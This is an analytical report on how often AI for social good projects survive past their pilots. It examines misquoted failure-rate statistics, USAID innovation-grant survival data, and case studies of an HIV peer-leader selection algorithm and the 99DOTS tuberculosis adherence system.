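# What happens to AI for social good projects after the pilot ends

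## What these projects are and how to tell whether they worked

AI for social good, also called AI for social impact, is AI built to meet a social, humanitarian or development need, usually with a charity, an aid agency or a government. Such projects have helped cities choose which water pipes to replace and park rangers predict where poachers will strike next. The research field is fairly young. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, counted 18 papers on such work at a set of major computing conferences in 2008 and 246 in 2019.

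Researchers disagree about what counts as AI for social good. Shi and colleagues chose to list areas of application, such as health, farming and transport, rather than define the field. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower definition: the work must aim at measurable social impact, mainly for groups that could not afford to commission AI research themselves. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the affected communities help design the system. A broad definition is safer for finding out what became of these projects, because strict definitions exclude many of the badly run ones from the count.

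A typical project involves four parties. The funder may be a government agency, a foundation or a technology company. The sums are modest: Majumdar and colleagues cite a McKinsey report that puts 55% of projects below $250,000. A technical team builds the system. This is often a university group, but some companies have teams for the purpose. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that Microsoft's team built for the Carter Center, a US peace charity, to sort reports from the Syrian war by type of attack. The partner organisation is the charity, agency or public body whose staff or clients use the system. The fourth party is the people the system should benefit, who may never see it.

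Any of the first three can propose a project. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from partner organisations about 14 projects for *Come to us first*. Seven of the 16 had started the project on their organisation's behalf, technical teams had approached another five, and employers had assigned the remaining four to theirs. The funder had a large say in what happened next, whoever had proposed the project. One interviewee's organisation sent several ideas to a technology company, which passed over the one the organisation ranked highest.

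### An invented project, from first meeting to last invoice

Suppose a charity has six mechanics on motorbikes who maintain 600 hand pumps in a rural district. When a pump breaks, the village waits about ten days for a repair. At a workshop, the charity's director describes the problem to a computer scientist from a university abroad, who suspects that old repair records could show which pumps are about to fail. Neither has money to pursue the idea. A technology company's foundation is offering one-year grants for AI projects, so the computer scientist writes a proposal and the director signs a letter of support.

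The team spends the first four months on the records. Half of the records are on paper, and the charity's office manager types them up in the evenings, unpaid. By month six a doctoral student has a model that ranks the pumps by their chance of breaking in the next month. The director points out that a ranking is little use to a mechanic who can reach four villages a day, so the student writes a second program that turns the ranking into a weekly route. From month eight to month eleven, two of the six mechanics follow these routes and like them. In month twelve the team publishes a paper, the foundation announces that AI is keeping water flowing in 100 villages, and the grant ends. The student graduates in the summer. In the autumn the university stops paying for the server, and the two mechanics go back to waiting for phone calls.

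Real projects have ended much like this. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees worked on a language model for analysing policy documents, under a grant that paid for three months of a student team's time. The students published a paper on it, but the organisation never used the model because the money had run out.

### The stages

The pump project followed, up to a point, the path that Perrault and colleagues drew from 12 years of their own work. The team first studies the problem by visiting the place, finding out who makes which decisions and with what budget, and gathering whatever data exist. In the prediction stage, a model estimates something that nobody can observe directly, such as which pump will break. In the decision stage, another program turns the estimates into a plan that stays within the limits on staff and money. The team then runs a field test to compare the plan with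 existing practice.

The next stage is routine use, when the system becomes part of somebody's ordinary job. Perrault and colleagues include it in the field test, but it should be a separate stage, since the pump project completed a field test and never reached routine use.

Projects can go wrong at any stage, even before anyone has written code. A researcher told Majumdar and colleagues about a conservation project that a senior official had welcomed enthusiastically. But the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns, and wanted nothing to do with AI.

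### Five questions

Accounts of these projects tend to group several different achievements under the word "success". It helps to ask about each one separately.

One question is whether the system was deployed, meaning that staff put it into routine work at some point, for however long. A pilot is a trial of a system with real users, limited in time, place and funding. The mechanics' four months were a pilot, and the pump routes were never deployed. Published papers use "deployed" more loosely. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a pilot as a small deployment, so readers have to check which sense an author intends. They write that a pilot can reveal whether a system is workable, whether people accept it and what gets in its way, but that it usually produces too little data to show whether the system is effective.

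One test is whether the system is still in use, meaning that it is running in routine work at a stated date after the pilot's funding has ended. The date matters because a system may later be dropped. Perrault and colleagues reported in 2020 that US air marshals were still using a scheduling system from 2009, which is good evidence of use in 2020 but doesn't show whether they use it today.

Who maintains the system? Maintenance means continuing to host, monitor, retrain and repair it. AI systems need more maintenance than most software, partly because of drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as live data diverge from the training data. If the pump charity switched to a new make of pump, a model trained on the old make would become less accurate at predicting failures, and the mechanics would get no warning. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) therefore recommends regular checks for drift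 and a partner organisation with the skills to keep the system going. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) likewise found that upkeep takes a continuous commitment rather than the one-time effort teams might have expected.

Funding for maintenance may not be enough on its own. One researcher whom Majumdar and colleagues interviewed had given wildlife organisations grants to hire maintenance staff, but the organisations still needed more technical support than his students could give. Wilder and Zhou propose building simpler tools, such as scorecards that a person can add up by hand, because few charities employ anyone who can maintain a complex model.

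Local ownership means that an organisation based where the system is used controls its budget, its data and the decision to change or stop it. This is separate from maintenance, since the pump charity could own its system outright and pay a firm in another country to run the server. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business-planning tool at a small-business centre, argues for a lighter kind of ownership, in which a community need not host servers but controls how people introduce the tool and adapt it locally. That probably helps a tool become established. It would not have saved the pump routes, which the university switched off even though the mechanics were happy with them, so the definition here includes the budget. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) would add the condition that the region where a system operates has the capacity to evaluate it.

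Measured impact is a change in people's behaviour or welfare shown against a comparison group. High accuracy and a large number of users don't count. For most projects, nobody knows whether such a change occurred. *Impact Matters!* (2026) criticises the use of many "AI for good" systems without any evaluation of their effects. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes completed studies as still scarce in its *AI Evidence Playbook*.

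### Four levels of evaluation

Part of the trouble is that "we evaluated it" can mean very different things. Engineers test the model, while economists measure how it affected people. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written by 30 experts convened by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, separates four levels of evaluation. It was designed for chatbots and similar tools, but its questions apply equally well to a pump-ranking model.

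| Level | Question | What would count as a yes in the pump project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | The pumps it ranks as risky do break more often |
| 2. Product | Do people use it, and keep using it? | Mechanics still open the weekly route after six months |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | Mechanics reach risky pumps before they fail |
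| 4. Impact | Do outcomes improve? | Villages go fewer days without water than similar villages without the system |

Failure at one level of the table usually causes failure at the higher levels, because people abandon a tool that gives bad answers, and a tool that nobody opens can't improve anyone's health. But success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, give the example of a helpline for pregnant women. Evaluators score the AI's replies against answers written by people and run checks, including whether a woman who reports a headache, vomiting and trouble seeing gets through to a nurse. A helpline could pass these tests perfectly and still receive no calls. A maths tutor could also pass level 2, with pupils logging on every day, and teach them nothing because they let it do the work.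 The mechanics could reach every risky pump in time, the change in behaviour the project wanted, but have no spare parts.

Some impressive results have the same gap. In an eight-month test in a Ugandan national park, Perrault and colleagues sent rangers to 27 areas that their model had marked as high or low risk for poaching. The rangers found about ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. This is strong level 1 evidence, and it comes from the field, not just from a computer. The test could not show whether fewer animals died as a result, which is a level 4 question.

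Some projects go from a pilot to wide use. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives pupils feedback on their essays, and a randomised trial measured its effects. Abrol and colleagues report that pupils with Letrus wrote more essays, had more individual contact with their teachers and scored higher on national writing tests than pupils without it. The state then extended the platform to all its schools, and six more states now use it.

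Evaluators disagree about when to attempt level 4. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to wait until a tool has passed the earlier levels, because a trial of an unreliable product wastes money. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes one impact evaluation as soon as the product works, followed by quick small experiments and a fresh impact evaluation once enough has changed. The case for evaluating early seems stronger for short-lived projects, because a team on a one-year grant will most likely run out of money around level 2 if it works through the levels in order.

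### Trials and p-values

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the intervention. The groups should therefore be alike on average in every other respect, so a clear difference in outcomes points to the intervention as the cause. When a system serves a whole clinic or village at once, researchers randomise clinics or villages instead of individuals.

Teams that can't run a trial often compare outcomes before and after launch, which can be misleading. Suppose that villages waited on average 14, 12 and 10 days for a repair in the three quarters before the pump routes began, and 9 days in the quarter after. Compared with the earlier average of 12 days, the routes seem to have cut the wait by three days. But the wait was already falling by two days a quarter and would have reached 8 days if the trend had continued, in which case the routes made the wait a day longer. Wilder and Zhou,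 who use a similar hypothetical, recommend that teams without a control group at least project the earlier trend forward, though the projection is itself a guess.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the trial if the intervention had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and it doesn't show whether the effect is big enough to matter.

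The convention is also easy to abuse. A team that checks 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless system should expect about one of them to have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. Wilder and Zhou therefore want teams to register their outcomes and methods publicly before collecting data. Many journals that publish field experiments require this, but AI conferences do not. Small trials, on the other hand, can easily miss a real effect, so a high p-value from a few dozen people is weak evidence that a system does nothing.

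### The larger claim

People also cite the fate of these projects when they debate the claim that broad participation steers advanced AI toward beneficial ends. Participation means the involvement of people outside the leading AI companies, as users, builders, advisers or decision-makers, and advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or near the most capable level of their time. In favour of the claim, Majumdar and colleagues present the field as a counterbalance to Big Tech, serving people whom the market neglects, and *Envisioning Communities* (2021) argues that marginalised communities should help decide what counts as good. A sceptic can point to the systems that stopped when their grants ended, and can add that a charity with a small model for ranking water pumps has gained no influence over the companies that train the most capable systems.

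## How many projects outlast their pilots

The direct way to measure how many projects outlast their pilots would be to list every project that ran a pilot in a given year and check five years later which systems were still running. Most published figures count something else, such as experts' opinions, papers or types of problem, and the one that looks most like a failure rate is a misquotation.

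### The 72% figure

Majumdar and colleagues write in their introduction that 72% of AI for social good projects "never leave the research and development phase", citing McKinsey's *AI for social good* (2024). But McKinsey's figure is the share of surveyed experts who thought most efforts so far had "focused on research and innovation rather than adoption and scaling".

The 72% is the share of experts who agreed that "most" efforts focus on research. If every expert knew the true share of research-focused efforts, all of them would have agreed whether it was 60% or 95%. At best, then, the survey supports the claim that more than half of efforts focus on research, and it relies on the opinions of people who probably hear about projects mainly through papers and conferences. A project that focuses on research can also move on to adoption later. The pump project spent seven of its twelve months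 on records and programs before any mechanic followed a route.

*Why AI Built to Help Gets Shelved*, Majumdar's blog post about the paper, takes the figure further from its original meaning. It says that of "600+ AI4SI projects studied", 72% never left research and the other 28% reached real-world deployment. But McKinsey collected about 600 use cases, not projects. A use case is a type of problem that AI could help with, such as spotting crop damage early from drone pictures, and it might have fifty projects behind it, or none. Majumdar and colleagues also describe the growth from 170 to 600 as a tripling of projects, but those numbers count use cases too. The 28% seems to be just 100 minus 72, which would make it the share of experts who did not agree with the statement.

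The claim that 55% of projects cost less than $250,000 needs a similar correction. McKinsey found that 55% of grants, not projects, were for $250,000 or less. A project that wins four grants of $200,000 counts as four small grants but has $800,000 to spend, so projects are larger than the misquoted figure suggests, though how much larger is unclear. McKinsey took the small grants as a sign of targeted research or smaller-scale deployment, and a small deployment may last for years.

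This does little to weaken Majumdar and colleagues' main argument, which rests on their interviews, but it removes the only figure in their paper that looks like a measured failure rate for the whole field.

### Thirty-eight projects

A list in the same paper gives almost the opposite impression. Majumdar and colleagues recorded the status of 38 projects, 33 from their interviewees and five of their own. The projects are sorted below by the location the paper gives for each.

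| Status | Africa or Asia | North America | Worldwide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 13 | 9 | 1 | 23 |
| Not deployed | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Research and development | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pilot, and results used in advocacy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Results used in advocacy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 21 | 1 | 38 |

Twenty-three out of 38 is 61%, more than double the 28% in the blog post. Like the 28%, the 61% is not a deployment rate, because of how the projects got onto the list.

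Majumdar and colleagues emailed corresponding authors who had published in the past five years at seven conference tracks and workshops on applied AI, along with co-authors who had published at the same venues. They interviewed the 26 people who agreed, of whom 21 were in the United States, three in India, and one each in Germany and the Netherlands. A project could be included only if someone on the team had published a paper and was willing to talk. Majumdar and colleagues warn that their findings apply mainly to university groups in richer countries.

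With so few interviewees, one person can also change the total a lot. One researcher is linked to six of the 23 deployed projects. Four of those six are patrol or scheduling systems for Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and the Los Angeles metro, which all have far more money and staff than the pump charity.

The regional split also suggests that the list is not a fair sample. If it were, deployment would succeed about 80% of the time in Africa and Asia and about 40% of the time in North America. It is hard to believe that systems deployed from another continent succeed twice as often. More likely, researchers based in the United States mentioned their overseas projects mainly when those had gone well, but mentioned projects closer to home regardless of how they turned out.

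The word "deployed" is also unclear. Majumdar and colleagues define it as "successfully deployed" and give no dates. One of their 23 projects used AI to choose which homeless young people in Los Angeles should spread advice about HIV prevention. Yadav, who worked on the project and co-wrote the paper that lists it as deployed, describes its history in a 2026 set of slides, *Deploying AI4SG Applications*, as several pilots and a clinical trial that ended in 2021, and adds, "No one is using it at the moment". By this account, the system may never have been used in routine work. This is the only entry for which a co-author's later account is available here, so it is unclear how many of the other 22 would need the same correction.

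The list also seems to leave out many failures. Majumdar and colleagues asked interviewees about their published project and then about others, especially any that had failed to deploy. According to Majumdar, nearly every interviewee had worked on at least one system that stayed in the lab. Yet the list shows only deployed projects for 15 of the 26 interviewees. If most of those 15 had a failure to report, around a dozen failures are missing, and adding twelve would lower the deployed share to 23 out of 50, or 46%. Some of the researchers' own failures are missing too. Yadav names five projects that failed to deploy, and three of them (on suicide prevention, online child sexual abuse and mental health triage) are not among the 38.

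### Papers and types of problem

Two other counts are based on publications. *Operationalizing AI for Good* counted the papers accepted under a special theme on social good at a 2021 language technology conference, and one of the twelve mentioned deployment. The sample is tiny, and authors usually publish early in a project's life, so some of the other eleven systems may have gone into use later. The one deployed system may also have stopped being used. The count does show that readers learn little from such papers about whether the systems are used.

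Shi and colleagues surveyed a much larger set, 1,176 papers from 2008 to 2019. They found that most had no link to real-world use beyond experiments on real data. Very few included a field test, and even fewer described a system in routine operation. The survey is probably the best evidence that most published systems never reach a pilot. It is much weaker evidence of what happens to those that do, because it is based on papers, which usually don't cover events after publication.

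Shi and colleagues also looked at what had happened to some of the deployed systems as of 2020. A website that matched buyers and sellers of farm produce in Uganda stopped updating in March 2018, at about the time its paper came out. A discussion forum for lectures was used for only one more semester after publication. Others lasted longer. Staff in Flint, Michigan, had resumed using a method for finding lead water pipes after a break, and a tool for planning anti-poaching patrols was about to expand to more than 600 conservation sites.

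The remaining count is of use cases. In 2018 McKinsey assembled its first library of them, covering about 160 types of social problem, and found an actual AI deployment for about a third. Many of these deployments were small tests, which count as pilots in this report. A single test anywhere in the world was enough for a use case to qualify as deployed, so the figure is closer to the share of use cases somebody has tried than to a success rate.

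The result also depends heavily on what counts as AI. McKinsey restricted the term to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, and so left out Flint's lead-pipe predictions. Including any kind of advanced analytics raised the share of use cases with a deployed solution from a third to three quarters.

### Following a funder's grants

A funder's list of grants is a better starting point, because the funder drew it up before anyone knew which projects would last. Google's AI Impact Challenge produced such a list. Google received 2,602 applications from 119 countries, 40% of them from organisations with no experience of AI. It chose 20 winners in 2019 and, according to its report *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, gave them $25 million and coaching from its AI experts. But the report is mostly about the applications. VentureBeat's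 *Google report assesses how AI can best serve humanity* pointed out that it offered no data on which kinds of project do the most good, and Google's spokesperson replied that this was not yet clear.

Google.org, the company's charitable arm, later reviewed all 32 challenges it had run since 2013, including the AI one, in *Innovating for impact*. The challenges had given more than $90 million to over 300 organisations. Google.org reported that 89% of projects had met their milestones or were on track to do so, a rate it called higher than one would expect. But milestones are tasks set for the grant period, so this rate doesn't measure how many projects lasted beyond it. The pump project, for example, could have met all its milestones in the month before its server went off.

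Google.org also surveyed grantees, and 90% of those that replied had raised further money. Eighty organisations replied, roughly a quarter of the total, and those that had closed or abandoned their projects were presumably less likely to do so. An organisation can also raise money after dropping the system that the grant paid for.

Follow-up evidence on whether projects survive has to come from outside AI. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) was a fund at USAID, the US government's aid agency, that gave small grants to test new ideas and larger ones to expand those that worked. The Center for Global Development counts 327 DIV investments in 53 countries over 14 years. The early ones included solar lighting, water filters, cheap reading glasses and software for health workers.

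Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, followed DIV's first 43 awards, which went to 41 innovations, and counted how many people each innovation had reached by May 2020. Kremer was DIV's scientific director and had helped to develop some of the innovations, so he had a stake in the results. Twenty-two per cent of the awards went to an innovation that reached more than a million people. The share was 17% for the 24 pilot awards, all under $100,000, and 25% for the 18 larger awards for testing. With so few awards, the difference is not statistically significant.

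Reaching a million people is a demanding test, and it doesn't measure whether a project stays in use. It would exclude a water filter that still serves 20,000 villagers but count a scheme that reached two million people in 2014 and closed in 2015. As a base rate for survival, 22% could therefore be too high or too low, though it is more likely too low, since more small projects must carry on than grow enormous.

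Kremer's results also show that a funder can do very well even if most projects fail, provided that a few successes are large and somebody measures them. By 2019, five of the 41 innovations had produced an estimated $281 million in net benefits. The whole set of awards cost $16 million, including administration, so the return was about $17 for every dollar spent, even if the other 36 innovations achieved nothing. According to the Center for Global Development, nine of the 41 reached more than a million people, but only five of those nine had high-quality data on impact.

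The closest thing to a survival count is the *Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) Lookback Study* (2022), which the contractor Integra carried out for USAID on grants in India. Integra wanted to learn whether each innovation was still available to the people it was meant for. It started with 40 closed grants, dropped those that had only paid for an evaluation, and counted repeat grants for the same innovation once, which left 24. It found people to interview about nine of these, and about three more with help from USAID staff. It excluded the other twelve.

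Nine of the twelve innovations (75%) were on the market at the end of 2021. Counting the twelve excluded grants, the survival rate could be anywhere from 38% (9 of 24), if none of those innovations survived, to 88% (21 of 24), if all of them did. The true rate is probably in the lower part of that range, because Integra found verifiable data scarcest for innovations that had left the market or never reached it.

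Integra also defined survival generously. It counted BioLite, which makes a cleaner-burning cookstove, as a success although the company left India after the economic troubles of 2016 and 2017 and now sells in Africa and the Philippines. It also counted Pixatel, whose maths app was meant for pupils in low-income schools, although the company had turned to selling through the app store, mostly to better-off families. Not counting either as a success gives a lower bound of 7 out of 24, or 29%, for innovations still serving the people the grants were meant to help.

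The size of the grant may matter too. Ten of the twelve grants that Integra followed up were above $500,000, and nine of the ten innovations they funded were on the market. The other two grants were below $160,000, and neither of those innovations had reached the market. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly since DIV gave its smallest grants to its least tested ideas, and two of the surviving innovations had also begun with a small first grant. But if small grants do make survival less likely, that is a problem for a field in which more than half of grants are for $250,000 or less.

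### What this implies for AI projects

Few AI systems described in research papers ever reach routine use, judging by Shi and colleagues' reading of more than a thousand papers, though their survey stops in 2019. Among projects that complete a pilot with a partner organisation, the Indian grants suggest that between 29% and 79% stay in use, and the figure is probably below the middle of that range.

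AI projects from universities seem likely to do worse than DIV's grantees. DIV required grantees to line up further funding before the grant ended, a condition that one-year AI grants rarely set. AI models can also lose accuracy when the data change, a problem that products such as solar lamps don't have. But software costs little to copy, and all three of the software products that Integra followed were on the market in some form. A guess that about a third of AI projects outlast their pilots would fit this evidence, but so would a half or a tenth.

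A more precise estimate is hard to make because projects that end leave few records. Researchers usually write up a system while it is new. When it stops, the student who built it may have graduated, and there is no new method to publish. The partner organisation has little reason to tell its donors. Even with help from USAID, which had funded the work and kept records of it, Integra could find an informant for only half of the grants. Published failures tend to be partial, since, as Shi and colleagues point out, papers often report only the difficulties that the team overcame.

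A modest bias of this kind can make it seem that most projects succeed. Suppose that 28 of 100 projects were deployed, and that a deployed project has an 80% chance of coming up in an interview or a paper, while any other project has a 20% chance. About 22 deployed projects and 14 others would be recorded, so 61% of the recorded projects would be deployed, the same share as in Majumdar and colleagues' list. The 80% and 20% are invented, so this is not an estimate of the true deployment rate, but it shows that the true rate could be less than half the share in a list like theirs.

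Some systems may also survive unrecorded because local staff run them and no researcher is there to write about them. Missing these systems makes survival look less common than it is. They are probably fewer than the unrecorded failures, since Integra had the most trouble documenting innovations that were off the market.

Collections of case studies tend to overrepresent projects that last. *AI for Impact at Scale*, a February 2026 report by Sajid for the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, profiles twelve organisations in poorer countries to show what makes their work with AI sustainable. All twelve are using AI now, so the report could not include an organisation that had given up on it. The seven projects in the following sections include at least one that has ended, but each left enough documents for an outsider to reconstruct what happened, so together they overstate how often projects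 last.

Studying only the projects that lasted can also give a misleading picture of why they lasted. Even if every one of them had an enthusiastic manager at the partner organisation, that would not show that enthusiastic managers keep projects alive, because the projects that vanished may have had them too.

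## Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention in Los Angeles

Homeless young people in the United States are about twenty times as likely to have HIV as those with stable housing, according to Yadav, Wilder and colleagues in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization*. Many homeless young people distrust adults, so one way to prevent HIV is to train a few of them as peer leaders, who then talk to their friends about condoms and HIV testing. The training is expensive, and a drop-in centre can usually offer it to only 15% to 20% of the young people who visit. The standard method is to choose those with the most friends at the centre. A team of computer scientists and social work researchers, based mainly at the University of Southern California, thought an algorithm could choose better.

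### Why the most popular people can be the wrong choice

Suppose a centre has ten young people and can train two of them as peer leaders. Ana and Ben are friends with each other and with the same four people, so each has five friends. Cleo is friends with the other three, who know nobody else at the centre.

Choosing by popularity means training Ana and Ben. Suppose anyone who has the information passes it to each friend half the time. Each of the four friends Ana and Ben share then has two chances to hear it and a 3/4 probability of hearing it, so three people hear on average. Cleo and her friends hear nothing. If the centre trains Ana and Cleo instead, Ana tells half of her five friends and Cleo tells half of her three, so four people hear on average. Some of the people Ana tells will also pass the information on within her circle, which brings the total to about five.

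Something similar happened in the team's first pilots, which involved 173 young people at two centres in Los Angeles. Each pilot used a different method to select leaders. When the team chose the most popular people, 21% of all friendships in the group were between two leaders, who had both already been trained. The figure was 8% with HEALER, the team's first algorithm to be used in the field. A month after the training, about 70% of the young people who were not leaders in the HEALER pilot had heard about HIV prevention from someone in the study, compared with 27% in the popularity pilot. But each method was tested on only one group, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

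### From HEALER to CHANGE

HEALER plans several rounds of training. It recommends three or four people, staff train them and ask them who is friends with whom, and HEALER uses the answers to choose the next few. Many friendships are uncertain, so there are far too many possible networks to check one by one. HEALER instead splits the network into pieces, samples possible versions of each piece, simulates how information would spread from different sets of leaders, and combines the results.

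To use HEALER, a centre needed a map of the whole friendship network. *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* (2016) proposed collecting friendship data through a Facebook application. But many homeless young people have limited access to social media, and their online friends are often not the people they spend time with. The alternative was to interview everyone, which took a dedicated research team days.

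*End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHANGE to get around this. Staff pick a young person at random, ask who their friends are, and then interview one of those friends, also picked at random. They repeat this until they have interviewed about a fifth of the group. The second interview is usually more useful because well-connected people appear on more friends' lists. In the example above, the average person has 2.4 friends, but a random friend of a random person has an average of 3.5. In the CHANGE pilot, the figures were 3.0 and 4.0.

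Nobody knows how often young people pass on what they hear, so CHANGE tries ten values for that probability and keeps the one whose plan does best in the worst case if another value is the true one. On two real networks, a plan based on a probability of 0.2 reached at least 89% as many people as the best possible plan at each of the other values shown. Some of the young people the centre invites never turn up, so CHANGE makes a new plan after each session based on who came. It runs in minutes on a laptop.

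In a pilot with 64 young people, staff interviewed 12 for CHANGE and trained 10 as leaders. A month later, 80% of the non-leaders they could find had heard about HIV prevention from a peer in the study. Only 34 people answered that survey, so it is weak evidence that CHANGE works better than HEALER, but it suggests that a centre could manage without the full map.

### The trial

The team then ran a much larger study, published as *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2021). *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) gives the detailed results. Between September 2016 and October 2018, the team enrolled 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres. (Yadav's slides give the number as 718.) CHANGE chose the leaders in one arm, the team trained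 the most popular people in another, and the third arm had only surveys. Leaders had a four-hour training and seven weekly half-hour check-ins.

Leaders talk to everyone around them, so the team could not randomise individuals within a centre. Instead, each centre hosted all three arms in turn, six months apart so that new visitors could replace the old ones. The study was therefore not a randomised trial in the sense used here. Each arm consisted of three groups of friends, and because the programme works by people influencing each other, the 713 participants provide less statistical evidence than 713 independent people would.

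The table shows what people reported at the start, after one month and after three months. The sexual behaviour is for the past month.

| Outcome | CHANGE chose leaders (253 people) | Most popular became leaders (209) | No programme (251) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 27%, 18%, 18% | 33%, 35%, 24% | 22%, 21%, 24% |
| Vaginal sex without a condom | 36%, 30%, 20% | 42%, 43%, 32% | 46%, 35%, 40% |
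| HIV test in the past six months | 74%, 82%, 75% | 67%, 80%, 74% | 72%, 81%, 83% |
| Average score on an HIV quiz | 58%, 69%, 65% | 56%, 64%, 63% | 57%, 63%, 59% |

The clearest result is for anal sex without a condom. Its odds, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, fell by 33% in the CHANGE arm relative to the arm with no programme (95% confidence interval: 5% to 54% reduction). The p-value is 0.03 in the results section and the table, but below 0.001 in the paper's abstract. The odds of vaginal sex without a condom fell by 25%, with a p-value of 0.08. With four outcomes to check, a single p-value below 0.05 could be luck, but both measures of condom use moved in the same direction, which makes that less likely.

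HIV testing did not improve relative to the arm with no programme, where it also rose and was highest at three months. In an earlier study, *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) followed 62 young people at one centre and found that testing rose from 58% to 76% over three months, while condom use hardly changed. That pilot had no comparison group, so testing might have risen without the programme, as it did in the later trial.

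The trial also provides weaker evidence for the algorithm than for peer leaders in general. Wilder and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that risky behaviour fell significantly in the CHANGE arm and not in the others. But a significant result in one arm and a non-significant result in another do not show that the arms differ. Between the start and the three-month survey, anal sex without a condom fell by nine percentage points in both the CHANGE arm and the popularity arm. CHANGE was ahead at one month, and Rice and colleagues argue that speed matters because homeless young people move on quickly. This is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison from a single survey, and the difference only just reached significance.

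Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Only 58% of participants answered the three-month survey, and only 52% did in the popularity arm. The arms also differed at the start. For example, 40% of the CHANGE arm were sleeping on the street, compared with 26% of the popularity arm. The analysis adjusted for this and other measured differences, but it could not adjust for unmeasured ones. All the behaviour was self-reported, and nobody measured HIV infections.

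Even so, this is better evidence than most AI for social good projects collect. On the four levels of evaluation, it gives moderate support at level 3 (changed behaviour) and none at level 4 (better health).

### Why the centres could not carry on

The software cost less than the training and check-ins. An average group in the trial had about 80 people and so needed about 16 leaders. The team paid each leader $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in, or up to $3,200 per group. Two or three facilitators ran each training for at most five leaders, and someone then had to hold check-ins for seven weeks.

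The centres supplied the rooms. A researcher on the project told Majumdar and colleagues that the social work team recruited the participants and provided all the labour, using its own funding. The researcher thought the centres would gladly have kept the programme if the team could have continued running it, but that they could not have run it themselves.

In their technical papers, Yadav, Wilder and colleagues say that service providers already choose the most popular people as peer leaders. If the three centres had been running peer-leader programmes, they could have switched to CHANGE by doing a dozen or so interviews. But they seem to have had no such programme, so when the researchers left there was nothing for the algorithm to improve.

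In 2021 Rice and colleagues wrote that they intended to put the algorithm online for any community agency to use for free, and that moving it into community settings might need more research. Agencies would still have needed to find the facilitators themselves. By 2026, as Yadav acknowledged, nobody was using the system, though it appears as deployed in the list of 38 projects.

### A simpler tool that lasted

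In the same slides, Yadav contrasts the HIV project with 99DOTS, a phone-based check on whether tuberculosis patients take their pills. Treatment takes months of regular doses, and the World Health Organization has long recommended that somebody watch the patient swallow each one, which burdens both patients and health workers. With 99DOTS, the pack hides an unpredictable phone number behind each dose, so patients have to take out the pill to see it. They then call the number for free, the system logs the dose, and health workers can see who has not called.

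*Impact of the 99DOTS digital adherence technology on tuberculosis treatment outcomes* reports that 99DOTS had engaged more than 500,000 people in India and gone into use in seven other countries. The figure for India is a running total, so it doesn't show how many patients use 99DOTS now, but it is far beyond the scale of a pilot.

Yadav suggests four possible reasons why 99DOTS outlived its research stage, all phrased as questions. It may have lasted because it was simple enough to explain to officials, whereas AI conferences reward complicated mathematics. The CHANGE paper, for example, includes a proof that its planning method achieves at least 39% of the best possible spread, which probably mattered more to reviewers than to drop-in centres. It may also have helped that 99DOTS was developed inside Microsoft with professional software developers rather than doctoral students, that people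 in India had the capacity to take it over, and that it needed very little data to get started.

Local capacity is the explanation that best fits the Los Angeles case. CHANGE needed little data and ran on a laptop, so neither data nor software engineering seems to have been the main obstacle there. But the two projects differ in all four ways, so this one comparison cannot show which difference mattered. A fifth difference may matter more. 99DOTS made an existing job easier, because government tuberculosis programmes already had to supervise patients and had staff to do it, while the peer-leader programme was an extra service that somebody had to start paying for.

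### What 99DOTS did for patients

*Digital adherence technology for tuberculosis treatment supervision* (Cattamanchi, Crowder and colleagues, 2021) reports that India had adopted 99DOTS widely before anyone evaluated it rigorously. The paper describes a randomised trial at 18 health facilities in Uganda. All the facilities began with their usual supervision, and three switched to 99DOTS each month in random order. Treatment was completed successfully by 70.9% of the 1,022 patients who started before the switch and 72.7% of the 891 who started after it. After adjustment the difference was 0.65 percentage points, and the results were consistent with anything from a harm of about seven points to a benefit of about nine.

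Only 52% of patients in the 99DOTS period enrolled in it, mainly because many others had no regular access to a phone. Among those who enrolled, 86.6% completed treatment, but the figures imply that only 58% of those who did not enroll completed it, well below the 71% under usual care. The most likely explanation is that 99DOTS attracted patients who would have done well anyway, as Cattamanchi and colleagues also warn. Some patients had also died or dropped out before they could enroll.

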